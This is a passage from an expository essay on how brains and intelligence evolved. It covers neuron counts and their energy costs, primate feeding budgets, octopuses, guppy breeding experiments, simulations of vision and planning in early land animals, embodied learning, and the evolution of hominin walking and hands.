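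Mammals also differ in how their neurons change as brains get larger. As a rodent lineage evolves a larger brain, its neurons also get larger, so the number of neurons rises more slowly than the brain's weight. Primates add neurons of about the same size. An owl monkey and a capybara each have about 1.5 billion neurons, although the capybara's brain is nearly five times heavier. An African elephant has about 257 billion, three times the human total, but almost all of them are in its cerebellum. Its cerebral cortex has about 5.6 billion, compared with 16 billion in ours.

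Kverková, Marhounová and colleagues (2022), in *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes*, extended the comparison to 251 species of mammals, birds and reptiles. At the same body mass, a bird's brain is about six times as large as a reptile's, and a mammal's about eight times, but both have roughly 20 times as many neurons. The goldcrest, a 4.5 g songbird, has 164 million neurons in its brain, while a 90 kg Nile crocodile has 83 million.

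Kverková and colleagues fitted these numbers to the family tree and found only four major increases in neurons relative to body size in more than 300 million years. They occurred at the origins of birds, of mammals, of the monkeys and apes, and of a group of land birds that includes owls, falcons, parrots and songbirds. Most of the extra neurons in birds and mammals are in the cerebellum, which has about 45 times as many neurons in birds as in reptiles, and 69 times as many in mammals. The telencephalon, the front part of the brain that contains the pallium, has 17 times as many in birds and 9 times as many in mammals. Better control of movement may therefore account for much of the growth, although the cerebellum also contributes to cognition.

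A neuron count is only a rough guide to what an animal can do. The review *Recent developments in parrot cognition* cites a survey in which bird species with more neurons in the pallium also innovated more often. But wiring also matters. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* describes an enlarged relay between the forebrain and the cerebellum in parrots that other birds lack. The location of the neurons matters too, as elephants show. *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence* warns against using similar neuron counts to dismiss the differences between humans and other species.

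### What a neuron costs

Neurons use energy even when an animal is resting, because they maintain a voltage across their membranes and keep signalling. The human brain is 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. In other vertebrates, the brain uses between 2 and 10 per cent of the body's energy.

Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, divided the brain's glucose use by its number of neurons in the six mammals for which both had been measured. The last column below uses their average, about 6 kilocalories a day per billion neurons.

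| Animal | Brain mass (g) | Neurons | Glucose per neuron (billionths of a micromole a minute) | Estimated cost of the brain (kcal a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mouse | 0.42 | 71 million | 5.2 | 0.4 |
| rat | 1.8 | 200 million | 6.1 | 1.2 |
| squirrel | 5.5 | 472 million | 7.1 | 2.8 |
| macaque | 87 | 6.4 billion | 4.9 | 38 |
| baboon | 149 | 10.9 billion | 6.0 | 66 |
| human | 1,509 | 86 billion | 5.4 | 516 |

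The number of neurons varies more than a thousandfold across these species, but the energy each neuron uses varies by only 40 per cent. The human brain therefore uses a lot of energy because it has so many neurons, not because each one uses an unusually large amount.

This average combines neurons from different parts of the brain, and a neuron in the cortex uses at least ten times as much energy as one in the cerebellum. The average works for most mammals because they have about four neurons in the cerebellum for every one in the cortex. It would greatly overstate the energy used by an elephant's brain, which has a larger share of its neurons in the cerebellum. It may not suit birds either. Kaya von Eugen and colleagues measured glucose use in awake pigeons in 2022 and found that each neuron used about a third as much as a mammal's. If other birds are similar, a crow's neurons use less energy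 than a mammal's as well as being tightly packed.

### A gorilla's energy budget

Whether a brain is too expensive depends on how much food its owner can find. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel (2012), in *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons*, modelled this for primates on a diet of raw food. Their equations combine into one:

hours of feeding a day = (70 × *M*^0.75 + 6 × *N*) ÷ (25.35 × *M*^0.526)

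*M* is body mass in kilograms and *N* is the number of neurons in billions. The top line is the energy, in kilocalories, that the resting body and the brain need each day. The bottom line is the energy an animal takes in per hour of feeding, which the model estimates from 11 primate species. Larger primates eat faster, but their intake rises more slowly with size than their needs do.

A gorilla of 124.7 kg has an estimated 33.4 billion neurons. Its body needs about 2,610 kcal a day and its brain another 200, and it takes in about 321 kcal an hour while feeding. It must therefore feed for about 8 hours and 45 minutes a day, less than 40 minutes of which goes to supplying the brain. Observed gorillas average nearly 8 hours and sometimes reach 10. After a long spell of rain, they make up for lost feeding time by resting less, which suggests they have little time to spare.

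Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel conclude that an ape cannot have both a very large body and a very large brain. For a gorilla's brain to reach 2 per cent of its body mass, the human proportion, it would need another 122 billion neurons and another 2 hours and 12 minutes of feeding a day, which would take it past the limit of about 10 hours. The main obstacle is the gorilla's body size. By the same equation, a gorilla with as many neurons as a human would need to feed for about 9 hours and 45 minutes a day, an hour more than with its actual brain and still just within the limit.

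The model's agreement with real feeding times is also weaker evidence than it seems. Nobody measured how much energy the 11 species took in. The model estimates each species' hourly intake by dividing its expected energy needs by the hours it spends feeding, so its predictions of feeding hours from energy needs partly reproduce the hours used to make those estimates.

Cornélio, de Bittencourt-Navarrete and colleagues (2016), in *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking*, dropped the assumption that larger primates eat faster. In their model, a gorilla that slimmed from 110 to 100 kg on the same daily food could support about 60 billion neurons, up from 33 billion. If we put the same weight loss into the original equation and keep feeding time fixed, the gorilla can support only about 39 billion, because in that equation a smaller animal also gathers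 less food per hour. The two models differ mainly in how food intake depends on size, and neither uses direct measurements of it. National Geographic raised the simpler possibility that gorillas have modest brains because they eat so many leaves, which take a long time to yield much energy.

Evidence from living populations gives some independent support to the argument that the energy a brain needs limits its evolution. Orangutans lose weight when fruit is scarce, and those in Borneo, where food is poorer, have smaller braincases than those in Sumatra. Brown bears have far fewer neurons in the cortex than their brain mass would predict, and *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* suggests that the reason is the energy needed to maintain so large a body. Food shortages could explain all of these findings, although other differences between the populations or species might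 contribute.

### How animals pay for larger brains

In 1995 Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed the expensive-tissue hypothesis, the idea that a lineage can evolve a larger brain if it shrinks another organ that uses a lot of energy. Their main example was the human gut, which is smaller than expected for a primate of our size. Their data came from humans and several monkeys and apes.

Ana Navarrete, Carel van Schaik and Karin Isler tested the expensive tissue hypothesis in 2011 on 100 species of mammals, including 23 primates. They measured organ size relative to fat-free body mass, because a fat animal's organs would seem small relative to its total mass. Cornélio and colleagues report that species with relatively large brains did not have smaller guts, hearts, lungs, kidneys, livers or spleens. They did tend to carry less fat. *Within species support for the expensive tissue hypothesis*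 found the same trade-off within a single species, the Pacific seaweed pipefish, in which females with larger brains stored less fat around their organs.

The mammal data are strong evidence against a general trade-off between gut size and brain size, but they don't show that brains need little energy. An animal can meet its brain's energy needs by eating more, breeding less or growing more slowly, and none of these changes the size of its liver.

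Warm-bloodedness may have made brains easier to fuel. A mammal or bird uses far more energy than a reptile of the same size to keep warm. If a small reptile needs 5 kcal a day at rest and a mammal of the same mass needs 50, extra neurons that use 0.5 kcal a day would raise the reptile's needs by 10 per cent and the mammal's by 1 per cent. Kverková and colleagues suggest that this is why neuron numbers rose so sharply at the origins of birds and mammals. They point to the naked mole-rat, a mammal that has a low metabolic rate and regulates its temperature poorly, and whose forebrain has about as few neurons for its mass as a reptile's.

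The mole-rat is a useful exception, but it also lives underground with little oxygen and almost no light. Without it, the argument rests mainly on two events, and birds and mammals have much else in common. Metabolic rate doesn't predict relative brain size very well within either group. Warm blood may have removed a limit on brain size that still applies to reptiles, without determining how large the brain became in any particular bird or mammal.

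Young animals have the most difficulty getting enough energy for a large brain, because they must grow it before they can use it to find food. Parents can supply that energy. A domestic chick walks and pecks within a day of hatching, while a crow hatches naked and helpless and depends on its parents for weeks. Michael Griesser and colleagues compared 1,176 bird species in 2023 and found that those whose parents feed the young for longer tend to have larger brains for their size. Mammal mothers provide similar support through long pregnancies and long periods of suckling. Causation could run both ways, since clever parents may also be better at providing food.

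Slow growth is a further disadvantage, especially for animals that lead dangerous lives. If a larger brain delays breeding by a year, only the fraction *s* of animals that survive the extra year will breed. To make up for this, the larger brain must enable the survivors to produce 1/*s* times as many young over their lifetimes. That is twice as many if half the animals die each year, but only 11 per cent more if 90 per cent survive. This calculation ignores changes in survival with age, but it shows why large brains evolve more easily in animals that already live long, such as elephants, parrots and apes. The correlation between large brains and long lives is hard to interpret, however, because a large brain may also help an animal to survive.

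### The octopus as an exception

The octopus fits almost none of this pattern. The common octopus has about 500 million neurons, but it is cold-blooded, lives only one or two years and usually breeds once. The mother guards her eggs and dies around the time they hatch. She gives her young yolk and protection but no food after hatching, and they have nobody to learn from.

About two-thirds of an octopus's neurons are in its arms, where they control the suckers and the details of each movement. That leaves perhaps 170 million in the head, about twice the number in a Nile crocodile's brain. An animal can therefore have a nervous system of this size without warm blood, a long life or devoted parents.

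The octopus may escape the usual limits because its neurons are useful as soon as it hatches. A hatchling must hunt and control its arms immediately, whereas a young ape spends years learning before it can feed itself well. The octopus's neurons may also need little energy. At the mammalian rate of 6 kcal a day per billion neurons, 500 million would use about 3 kcal a day, the energy in three or four grams of crab meat. The true figure is uncertain because octopus neurons have a different structure from mammalian ones and work at a different temperature.

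Piero Amodio and colleagues suggested in 2019 that losing the shell led to both the intelligence and the short lives of octopuses. A soft body can squeeze into crevices and handle prey, but it is also good food for fish. Heavy predation would favour animals that could hide, deceive and find new food. It would also favour early breeding, since few animals would survive to breed late. The proposal explains why octopuses combine intelligence with a short life, which is unusual, but it is difficult to test because the lineage that lost its shell and evolved a larger nervous system left very few fossils. A short life could also have stopped octopuses from evolving greater intelligence, since an animal that dies within two years has little time to benefit from what it learns.

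### Why most mobile animals have small brains

Reptiles have crawled, climbed, swum and hunted for more than 300 million years, but Kverková and colleagues found no major increase in neuron numbers among reptiles other than birds. If limited mobility had been the only obstacle to intelligence, more reptiles should have evolved large brains, as crows and apes did. Their brains may have stayed small because the right mutations never arose, or because larger brains did arise but gave no net advantage.

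An experiment on guppies favours the second explanation. In 2013 Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues reported that they had bred guppies for larger or smaller brains relative to body size. After only two generations, the brains of the two lines differed by about 9 per cent. The population therefore already had the inherited variation needed for larger brains and did not need a rare new mutation. Females from the large-brained line did better on a test that required them to distinguish between different numbers of symbols, but the large-brained fish also had smaller guts and produced 19 per cent fewer young in their first brood. A 9 per cent difference is very small compared with the 20-fold gap in neurons between reptiles and birds. Larger changes may need new ways to pack, connect and supply neurons, and some of those could be rare.

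Brains have also shrunk in some lineages, as we would expect if they take a lot of energy to maintain. Kverková and colleagues note that newts and salamanders have reduced brains, and that snakes have lost neurons in the cerebellum. Snakes probably needed fewer of those neurons after they lost their limbs. A lineage that loses part of its brain when it needs it less had already evolved that part, so an inability to evolve it is not what holds the lineage back.

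The comparisons between species are weaker evidence than the guppies. Because species share ancestors, hundreds of them may represent only a handful of independent changes, and just four for the major increases in neuron numbers. Results can also depend on which variables researchers include. *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* describes a study that linked relative brain size to mating system, but the link disappeared when a later analysis included how the animals' bodies are adapted to their way of foraging.

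The drawbacks of a larger brain are also too easy to invoke after the fact, since biologists can claim that they would outweigh the benefits for any animal with a small brain. To test the idea, biologists need to measure the drawbacks and benefits separately, as the guppy experiment did on a small scale. Nobody has done this for a crow or a dolphin. Still, large brains evolved in several mobile lineages, selection can enlarge a brain quickly, and most mobile animals have kept small ones. A balance of drawbacks and benefits that seldom favours more neurons can explain all three facts, while neither a shortage of capable bodies nor the rarity of the invention can.

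## Computer simulations of bodies, vision and planning

The benefits of a larger brain are hard to measure in living animals, partly because one thing rarely changes alone. When a lineage moves to a new habitat, its diet, senses, body and enemies usually change too. In a computer simulation, researchers can change one factor and keep the rest the same. For example, they can simulate the same prey being chased across open ground and through thickets, or remove its ability to plan without changing its eyesight. The results apply only to the simulated world, so researchers have to argue separately that the real world is similar.

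### Larger eyes and the move to land

About 385 million years ago, some fish began to evolve into four-legged land animals. The neuroscientist and engineer Malcolm MacIver, the palaeontologist Lars Schmitz and colleagues studied how this change affected the animals' vision in *Massive increase in visual range preceded the origin of terrestrial vertebrates* (2017). They measured the eye sockets and skulls of 59 extinct fish and early tetrapods (vertebrates with four limbs). According to Optometry Today's *The eyes have it* (2017), they also built 1,000 possible family trees for these animals, so the result does not depend on one guess about how the species were related.

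EARTH Magazine's *Evolution of eyes, not limbs, led fish onto land* reports that the average eye socket grew from 13 to 36 mm over about 12 million years. The eyes also moved from the sides of the head to the top. In MacIver and Schmitz's reconstruction, both changes came well before fins became limbs fit for land. In one group that later returned to living entirely in water, the average socket shrank to 14 mm.

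MacIver and Schmitz then adapted an existing model of vision to estimate how far the animals could see. Quanta Magazine's *Why Did Life Move to Land?* (2017) gives these distances:

| | Smaller eye | Larger eye |
|---|---|---|
| in water | just over 6 m | nearly 7 m |
| in air | 200 m | 600 m |

Larger eyes help so little in water because water scatters and absorbs light over a short distance, between 10 cm and 2 m in shallow fresh water. In air the distance is 25 to 100 km. A simplified calculation shows the effect. The contrast between an object and its background fades with distance *r* as

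contrast = *C*₀ × e^(−*r*/*a*)

where *C*₀ is the contrast close up and *a* is the distance over which it falls to 37 per cent. An eye three times as wide collects nine times as much light, which lets it detect roughly a third of the contrast. It can therefore see farther by *a* × ln 3, or about 1.1*a*. If *a* is 1 metre, the larger eye gains 1.1 metres, however far the smaller one could see. In air, contrast barely fades over a few hundred metres. What matters there is the size of the image inside the eye, so an eye three times as large can make out the same object three times as far away.

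Raising the eyes above the surface helps even more than enlarging them. The figures in the table imply that an unchanged eye sees about 33 times as far in air as in water. MacIver gave EARTH Magazine a figure of 70, presumably for different conditions. He and Schmitz infer that these animals hunted like crocodiles, watching for invertebrates on the shore with their eyes just out of the water. Because they could see this food but not reach it, selection would then have favoured fins that could carry them to it.

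Large eyes need a lot of energy, and in Northwestern Engineering's *Vision, Not Limbs, Led Fish onto Land 385 Million Years Ago* (2017), Schmitz says the question is whether the benefit was worth the "metabolic toll". In water it usually wasn't. Eye sockets nearly tripled in size once animals were looking through air, and shrank again in the group that returned to water. We would expect this pattern if energy needs limited eye size. Fish could have evolved larger eyes earlier, but would have gained little from them.

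The order of events is less certain than the optics. The oldest known tetrapod footprints are about 390 million years old, older than any tetrapod skeleton, so animals with feet may have existed before some of the finned animals in the sample died out. Those finned animals would then be late survivors of an earlier stage. The family trees could still give the right order, since a late species can preserve an old condition, but the dates would be wrong. *Parmastega*, a tetrapod from Russia about 372 million years old, fits the comparison with crocodiles. It had raised eye sockets and a weakly ossified skeleton behind the head, so it probably spent most of its time at the water's surface.

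### Planning against habit on a grid

An animal that can see a hundred times as far in every direction can survey a million times the volume, and it has longer to act on what it sees. MacIver told Quanta Magazine that a fish can usually only react, whereas a land animal has time to compare several possible futures. Mugan and MacIver (2020), in *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, tested whether comparing futures would help an animal survive.

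They put a prey animal on a grid of 15 by 15 cells. It had to reach a safe cell at least 14 moves away before a predator caught it. The predator chased the prey three-quarters of the time and otherwise moved at random, and it was on average one and a half times as fast. On each turn, a prey that planned went through the following steps:

1. It looked for the predator. If it couldn't see it, it worked out where the predator might have gone since the last sighting.
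2. It tried out sequences of moves in imagination, along with the predator's likely replies, up to a limit of 5,000 imagined positions.
3. It made one move, favouring those that had turned out well in imagination, and planned again after the predator had moved.

Even with 5,000 positions, the prey could examine all its options for less than half the journey, because four possible directions at each step give 4⁶ = 4,096 sequences of six moves.

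A prey that relied on habit chose a complete route from a library and followed it to the end, even if the predator stepped into its path. Mugan and MacIver filled the library with routes on which planning prey had survived, so both kinds of prey started with the same knowledge. The habit prey became more likely to reuse routes that kept working.

The first experiment represented open water as an empty grid, in which the prey could see between one and five cells ahead. Prey that saw farther survived more often, and they gained more from imagining extra positions. But habit did about as well as the deepest planning at every visual range. Nearly all the successful routes followed the edge of the grid, so prey that had learned to stay near the edge had little need to plan.

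In the second experiment, the prey could see across the whole grid except where obstacles blocked its view. Mugan and MacIver made 20 random grids at each of ten levels of clutter and measured the clutter as

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

where *p* is the share of cells that contain an obstacle. Planning was most useful when *H* was between 0.4 and 0.6, which works out at roughly 18 to 33 blocked cells out of 225. In these grids, planning prey survived more often than habit prey, and a difference as large as the one Mugan and MacIver found would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 experiments. With less clutter or more, they found no significant difference.

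The prey's behaviour also changed in the moderately cluttered grids, where it hid behind obstacles, moved back and forth to stay out of sight, and lured the predator to one side before escaping on the other. Mugan and MacIver had not programmed these tactics directly. When they limited the prey's sight to one, three or five cells in the grids with the most varied escapes, hiding seemed to disappear. Planning prey then survived much less often, and did no better than prey that acted on habit and could see the whole grid.

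### A worked example

A much smaller grid shows why planning depends on both distance vision and the layout of the ground. A prey animal at P has to reach safety at S. A pond, marked #, blocks its way but not its view. A predator waits at one of two equally likely cells, marked X, and catches anything that comes within one step.

```
.  .  S  .  .
.  #  #  #  .
X  #  #  #  X
.  #  #  #  .
.  .  P  .  .
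```

A prey that goes left out of habit survives half the time. A prey that plans but sees only one step ahead does no better, because it meets the predator before seeing it. A prey that plans and sees four steps ahead always survives, because it can spot the predator from P and go round the other side. Seeing four steps ahead does not help the habit prey, which goes left regardless.

| Layout | Habit | Planning, sees 1 step | Planning, sees 4 steps |
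|---|---|---|---|
| no pond | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| pond with a path on each side | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| pond with the right-hand path blocked | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Without the pond, the prey can walk straight up the middle, and no predator at X will reach it. With only one path, the prey has no choice of route, even if it sees the danger. Planning helps in the middle row, where there are two routes and the better one depends on where the predator is. In Mugan and MacIver's grids, the obstacles also blocked the view, which gave the prey places to hide but made the predator harder to keep track of.

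### Which real habitats reward planning

To connect the grids with real places, Mugan and MacIver used lacunarity, a measure of how unevenly gaps are spread, which ecologists calculate from maps. They collected values for seabeds, seagrass, salt marshes, reefs, grasslands and forests, then sorted their grids into three groups by lacunarity. Planning beat habit on the land-like grids, but not significantly on those that resembled open coastal water or crowded underwater habitats. The land-like grids where planning did best had clusters of open and closed ground, like a savanna.

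The sorting is rough. The groups contain 70, 139 and 42 grids, a total of 251, but there were only 200 grids, so at least 51 count as both land and water. The result for coastal water just missed significance, and that group had half as many grids as the land group, which gave it less chance of reaching significance. The simulations support a link between patchy ground and planning much better than a link between land and planning, because land can be as open as a seabed or as crowded as a reef.

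Some animals don't fit a simple division between water and land either. Octopuses are among the invertebrates with the best evidence of planning, and they live in the sea. Groupers hunt together with moray eels. Dolphins evolved large brains after their ancestors had returned to the water, although their echolocation reaches much farther underwater than sight does. Mugan and MacIver mention all three, and also accept that planning probably began in mammals with more stable problems, such as finding a safe way past a known den by smell. Barbara Finlay, an evolutionary neuroscientist, made a similar point about the earlier study when she told Quanta Magazine that she doubted planning arose with vision alone. She gave the example of salmon, which use smell to find their way upstream.

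Habit was also a weak baseline for judging planning. Most animals without foresight can at least turn away from a predator in front of them, much as the robber fly adjusts its flight to a moving target, but the prey that acted from habit could not. Some of the planners' advantage must therefore have come simply from responding to what they saw. Mugan and MacIver's comparison between deeper and shallower planning avoids this problem, because all of those prey could respond to what they saw. Imagining more positions helped most in moderate clutter, so looking ahead seems to have helped in itself.

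### Bodies that make learning easier

In MacIver's work, an animal's surroundings determine what its brain can gain. In *Embodied Intelligence via Learning and Evolution*, Gupta, Savarese and colleagues (2021) let bodies evolve in a simulation and found that the shape of the body can affect how much the brain has to learn. Their creatures had a sphere for a head and up to ten jointed cylinders for limbs, which allowed about 10¹⁸ different bodies.

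Each run began with 576 random bodies. Every body got a neural network with random settings, which learned to control it by trial and error over 5 million steps. A creature's score was the reward it was earning at the end of training. The program then repeatedly picked four creatures at random and copied the body of the best one with a mutation, such as an extra pair of limbs or a stiffer joint. The copy was trained from scratch, so it inherited nothing its parent had learned. Each new creature replaced the oldest one. After 4,000 bodies, about ten generations had passed.

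Gupta and colleagues did this in three environments. Creatures crossed flat ground in the first and hills, steps and rubble in the second. In the third, they had to push a box to a target over the same rough ground. Later generations learned faster in all three. Within ten generations, the average time the best 100 creatures needed to reach a fixed standard had halved. In one lineage on flat ground, an eighth-generation creature scored twice as high as its first ancestor and matched that ancestor's final score in a fifth of the time.

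This is a version of the Baldwin effect, which the psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed in the 1890s. If young animals have to learn to walk and slow learners often die, any inherited change that makes walking easier to learn will spread, until the young can walk almost from birth. Each generation has less to learn, even though no animal inherits what its parents learned. In the simulation, some of the changes that made learning easier were in the creatures' bodies. On flat ground, for example, creatures broke their falls with a single front limb, but on rough ground many evolved two matching front limbs, so their networks had less to learn about balance.

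Gupta and colleagues consider their result a stronger form of the effect, because the score depended only on final performance and not on how fast a creature learned. They found that stable, energy-efficient bodies both learned faster and performed better in the end, so selecting for performance also selected for faster learning. However, training stopped after 5 million steps, and a creature that was still learning by then would have scored badly. Selection therefore rewarded fast learning indirectly, as it does when a young animal has to find food before winter.

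The environment also affected how well the bodies could learn new tasks. Gupta and colleagues took the ten best bodies from each environment and trained them from scratch on eight other tasks, such as climbing a slope, getting round obstacles and moving a ball. Bodies that had evolved to push boxes over rough ground beat those from flat ground on seven of the eight. The advantage grew when the researchers cut the training to a fifth. All the creatures started with the same kind of network and learned in the same way, so these differences came from their bodies.

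Stanford HAI's *How Bodies Get Smarts* (2021) says the findings suggest that embodiment is key to the evolution of intelligence. That goes further than the experiment, in which every task involved moving the body or pushing something. The experiment shows that a good body makes physical skills easier to learn. Gupta and colleagues mention an older conjecture that this could free an animal to learn more complex behaviour, and in our ancestors even language, but they did not test it. Easier learning could equally lead to a smaller brain, as probably happened in the cerebellum of snakes.

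### What the researchers supplied

Gupta and colleagues provided working joints, motors, senses and left-right symmetry from the start, and even the random bodies in the first generation did fairly well. Real animals had to evolve muscles and nerves first. The simulation therefore starts at a point that life took more than three billion years to reach, so its ten generations don't show that good bodies are easy to evolve.

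Mugan and MacIver gave their prey even more, including a perfect map, an accurate model of the predator's behavior, and a planning method taken from game-playing programs. Planning could not evolve in their simulation, so we cannot use the result to judge whether it was a rare innovation. They also defined survival as reaching one particular cell, so only escaping from a chase mattered. An animal that spends most of its day looking for food might gain more from a good memory or a different kind of planning.

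Planning also took no energy in the simulation, so a prey that imagined 5,000 positions before every move needed no more food than one that imagined a single position. The simulation therefore measures how much an animal can gain from planning, but not how much energy it would need to build and run the neurons.

### When planning is worth its cost

The guppies bred for larger brains give an idea of how large the gain might have to be. They had 19 per cent fewer young in their first brood. If an animal had 19 per cent fewer throughout its life, its chance of surviving to breed would have to rise by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.81, or about 1.23, to make up for the loss. In a species where half the young survive, about 62 per cent would have to. In Mugan and MacIver's open water, planning gained nothing over habit, so selection would remove even a planning system that reduced the number of young by much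 less. On patchy ground with a long view, planning might improve survival enough to make up for the lost young.

Embodiment could then have delayed intelligence by keeping the benefits of thinking too small to justify the resources it takes. An animal's body determines how far it can see and how it can respond to what it sees, and both affect how much it can benefit from thinking. This differs from Brooks's view, because a fish may swim very well and have good eyes but still have little use for planning.

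An animal can also reduce the effort of planning by doing it only when needed. Mugan and MacIver simulated a third kind of prey, which followed habits in parts of the grid with few connections to the rest and planned when it entered well-connected areas, where it had more routes to choose from. Its survival did not differ significantly from that of prey that always planned. Rats seem to do something similar. They pause at difficult junctions in a maze, and the brain activity that represents their position shifts to places ahead of them along the possible paths.

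Seeing farther cannot be enough by itself, though. Many reptiles live on land and see well, but there is little evidence that they plan. Mugan and MacIver suggest that reptiles' brains may be too small or too slow. With four possible moves at each step, looking six moves ahead means considering 4,096 sequences, while looking 14 moves ahead means considering about 268 million. Warm-blooded animals can run their neurons faster, which may be why birds and mammals could use distance vision to plan, although reptiles had it too. If so, distance vision removed one obstacle to planning about 385 million years ago, but for a long time afterwards most land animals had too few fast neurons to benefit.

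Other researchers have taken up the idea with different degrees of caution. *From water to land*, a 2024 paper on the light-sensitive cells of the eye, proposes only that the longer view "may have driven" the growth of more complex brains on land. *A short natural history of mental time travels*, a 2024 review, gives the idea a larger place in the history of foresight and adds that evolving a neck let animals scan far more of their surroundings. Both rely on MacIver's work for the link between sight and planning, so they are not independent evidence for it.

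Comparing living species could provide evidence for the hypothesis. If it is right, animals that have to outwit others over long distances in patchy landscapes should plan better than close relatives from dense forest or open plains, even when their brains are the same size. Mugan and MacIver point out that the Okavango Delta in Botswana, which resembles the places where early human ancestors lived, has the mixture of open and closed ground that favoured planning in their grids. Lions and antelopes live there too, so the landscape alone cannot explain how our lineage evolved.

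## The human lineage: walking, hands, brains and culture

The human lineage separated from that of chimpanzees about 7 million years ago. Humans and all our extinct relatives since the split are called hominins. *Environmental Context of Hominin Foot Evolution* describes the site of the oldest known hominin as a mosaic with considerable tree cover. Patchy ground like this favoured planning in Mugan and MacIver's grids, but hominin brains stayed about the size of an ape's for most of the next five million years.

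| First appearance of… | Years ago | Main evidence | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| upright walking | 7 million | thigh bone from Chad | disputed; secure by about 4 million |
| human-like features of the hand | before 3 million, perhaps 6 million | thumb and finger bones | complete early hands are very rare |
| stone tools | 2.9–2.6 million | sharp flakes from Kenya and Ethiopia | possible tools at 3.3 million |
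| sustained brain growth | 2 million | skulls | steady or in bursts |
| controlled fire | 1 million–400,000 | burnt bone, hearths | wildfires leave similar traces |
| *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 | skulls | where to draw the line with earlier humans |
| symbolic objects | 140,000–100,000 | shell beads, engraved pigment | older marks may or may not have had a meaning |
| farming | 12,000 | remains of altered crop plants | began separately in several regions |

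### Walking with a small brain

The oldest candidate for an upright walker is *Sahelanthropus tchadensis*, from deposits that *Parting ways* dates to between 7.34 and 7.10 million years ago. *Earliest evidence of hominin bipedalism in Sahelanthropus tchadensis* (Williams, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines a thigh bone and two forearm bones from the same site as the species' skull. The bones most resemble a chimpanzee's in overall shape, but the shaft of the thigh bone twists inwards, as in hominins, rather than outwards, as in living great apes. The thigh bone also has a small bump, so far known only in hominins, where a ligament at the front of the hip attaches.

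Limb proportions are weaker evidence. Williams and colleagues estimate that the forearm bone was 83 per cent as long as the thigh bone, while in African apes the two are nearly equal. Because both ends of the thigh bone are missing, the true figure could be anywhere from 72 to 97 per cent, which overlaps with apes. Another team had already rejected earlier arguments from these bones because some of the features also occur in animals that don't walk upright.

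The evidence for upright walking is more secure in *Australopithecus*, whose oldest fossils are about 4.2 million years old. It walked upright on the ground but still spent a lot of time in trees. Its brain had a volume of about 450 ml, compared with 1,350 to 1,500 ml in our species. Upright walking therefore came at least two million years, and possibly five million, before sustained brain growth.

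This order rules out large brains as the cause of upright walking, but it doesn't show that walking caused large brains. Walking may have freed the hands for work in which a better brain was an advantage. A change in food could also have favoured walking first and large brains later, or the two may have had separate causes. The long gap suggests that walking alone was not enough, as does *Paranthropus*, a group of upright hominins with huge teeth whose brains stayed not much larger than an ape's. The University of Chicago's *Scientists unearth 2.6-million-year-old hominin fossil in Ethiopia* reports that *Paranthropus* was as widespread and versatile as our own genus, *Homo*, so a small brain was not an obvious handicap.

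### Thumbs and brains in 95 species

One lineage provides only one sequence of events. To test whether hands and brains are connected, researchers need many species in which both have changed. Baker, Barton and Venditti (2025), in *Human dexterity and brains evolved hand in hand*, compared 95 living and extinct primates. They measured the bones at the base of the thumb and index finger, because a thumb that is long for the hand makes it easier to grip small objects. After allowing for how the species are related, they fitted

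log(thumb) = *a* + *b* × log(finger) + *c* × log(brain)

and obtained a *c* between 0.11 and 0.13. Doubling the size of the brain therefore goes with a thumb about 2^0.12 = 1.09 times as long, or 9 per cent longer, for the same length of finger. Without the six hominin species, *c* was between 0.08 and 0.11, so humans and our relatives did not create the pattern.

Nearly all the hominins had longer thumbs than other primates with fingers of the same length. When Baker and colleagues accounted for brain size, only *Australopithecus sediba* still had a longer thumb than expected. The 28 living species known to use tools did not have longer thumbs than the other living species, so a long thumb in a fossil is not evidence of tool use.

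In the 49 species with suitable data, a doubling of neocortex volume went with a thumb 12 to 15 per cent longer. Baker and colleagues found no detectable link between thumb length and the size of the cerebellum, which surprised them because the cerebellum helps to control fine movement. They suggest that the link with the neocortex comes from the parts that control the hand and combine touch with vision.

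Thumb length doesn't capture everything about dexterity, but in 41 species it predicted how freely the thumb and index finger could move a small object between them. The larger problem is that the comparison can't show whether hands or brains changed first, or how much of the brain's growth served the hand. By the same equation, a brain three times as large goes with a thumb only 14 per cent longer, but even a small change in a bone might require a lot of new neural control.

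### What primates do with their hands

For *Manipulation complexity in primates coevolved with brain size and terrestriality* (2016), Heldstab, Kosonen and colleagues watched 36 species of non-human primates handle food in zoos and recorded 962 episodes. They sorted these into eight types by whether the animal used one hand or two, moved its fingers together or separately, and handled one object or two at once. Species that managed a harder type could usually manage the easier ones too, so the types formed a scale from 1 to 8. A species' score was the average of the highest level it reached in each episode.

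Among species with the same body mass and way of life, doubling brain size raised the score by about 0.9 of a level. Living mostly on the ground instead of in trees raised it by about the same amount. An animal on the ground needs its hands less for support, and a tool it drops stays within reach. Diet quality made no detectable difference.

Heldstab and colleagues also found a link between complex handling and the neocortex, but none with the cerebellum. They suggest that such handling may depend more on cognition than on motor skill, whereas Baker and colleagues attribute much the same result to sensorimotor control. Neither study can settle this, because the neocortex is involved in both and the samples were small. The disagreement illustrates Barton and Barrett's point that cognition and sensorimotor control are hard to separate.

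For comparison, Heldstab and colleagues watched people eating in a cafeteria at the University of Zurich. The diners scored 5.40, above the 4.98 that the trend in other primates predicted for a brain of human size. The team suggests that walking on two legs gave human hands an additional advantage. But the diners presumably used cutlery, which other people invented and taught them to use, so some of the difference may come from culture.

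An earlier study of carnivores found no relation between brain size and forelimb dexterity, perhaps because paws are poor at grasping. A larger brain may improve dexterity only in animals whose bodies can make use of it. Skills also seem to depend on one another. *When ontogeny recapitulates phylogeny* reports that the young of 36 primate species acquire six ways of handling objects in the same order, though some species take far longer than others.

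Given these results, hands probably helped make larger brains worthwhile. The results do not show that hands were the bottleneck in the final stage of the evolution of intelligence, because primates had been grasping things for tens of millions of years before hominins appeared.

### Growth within species

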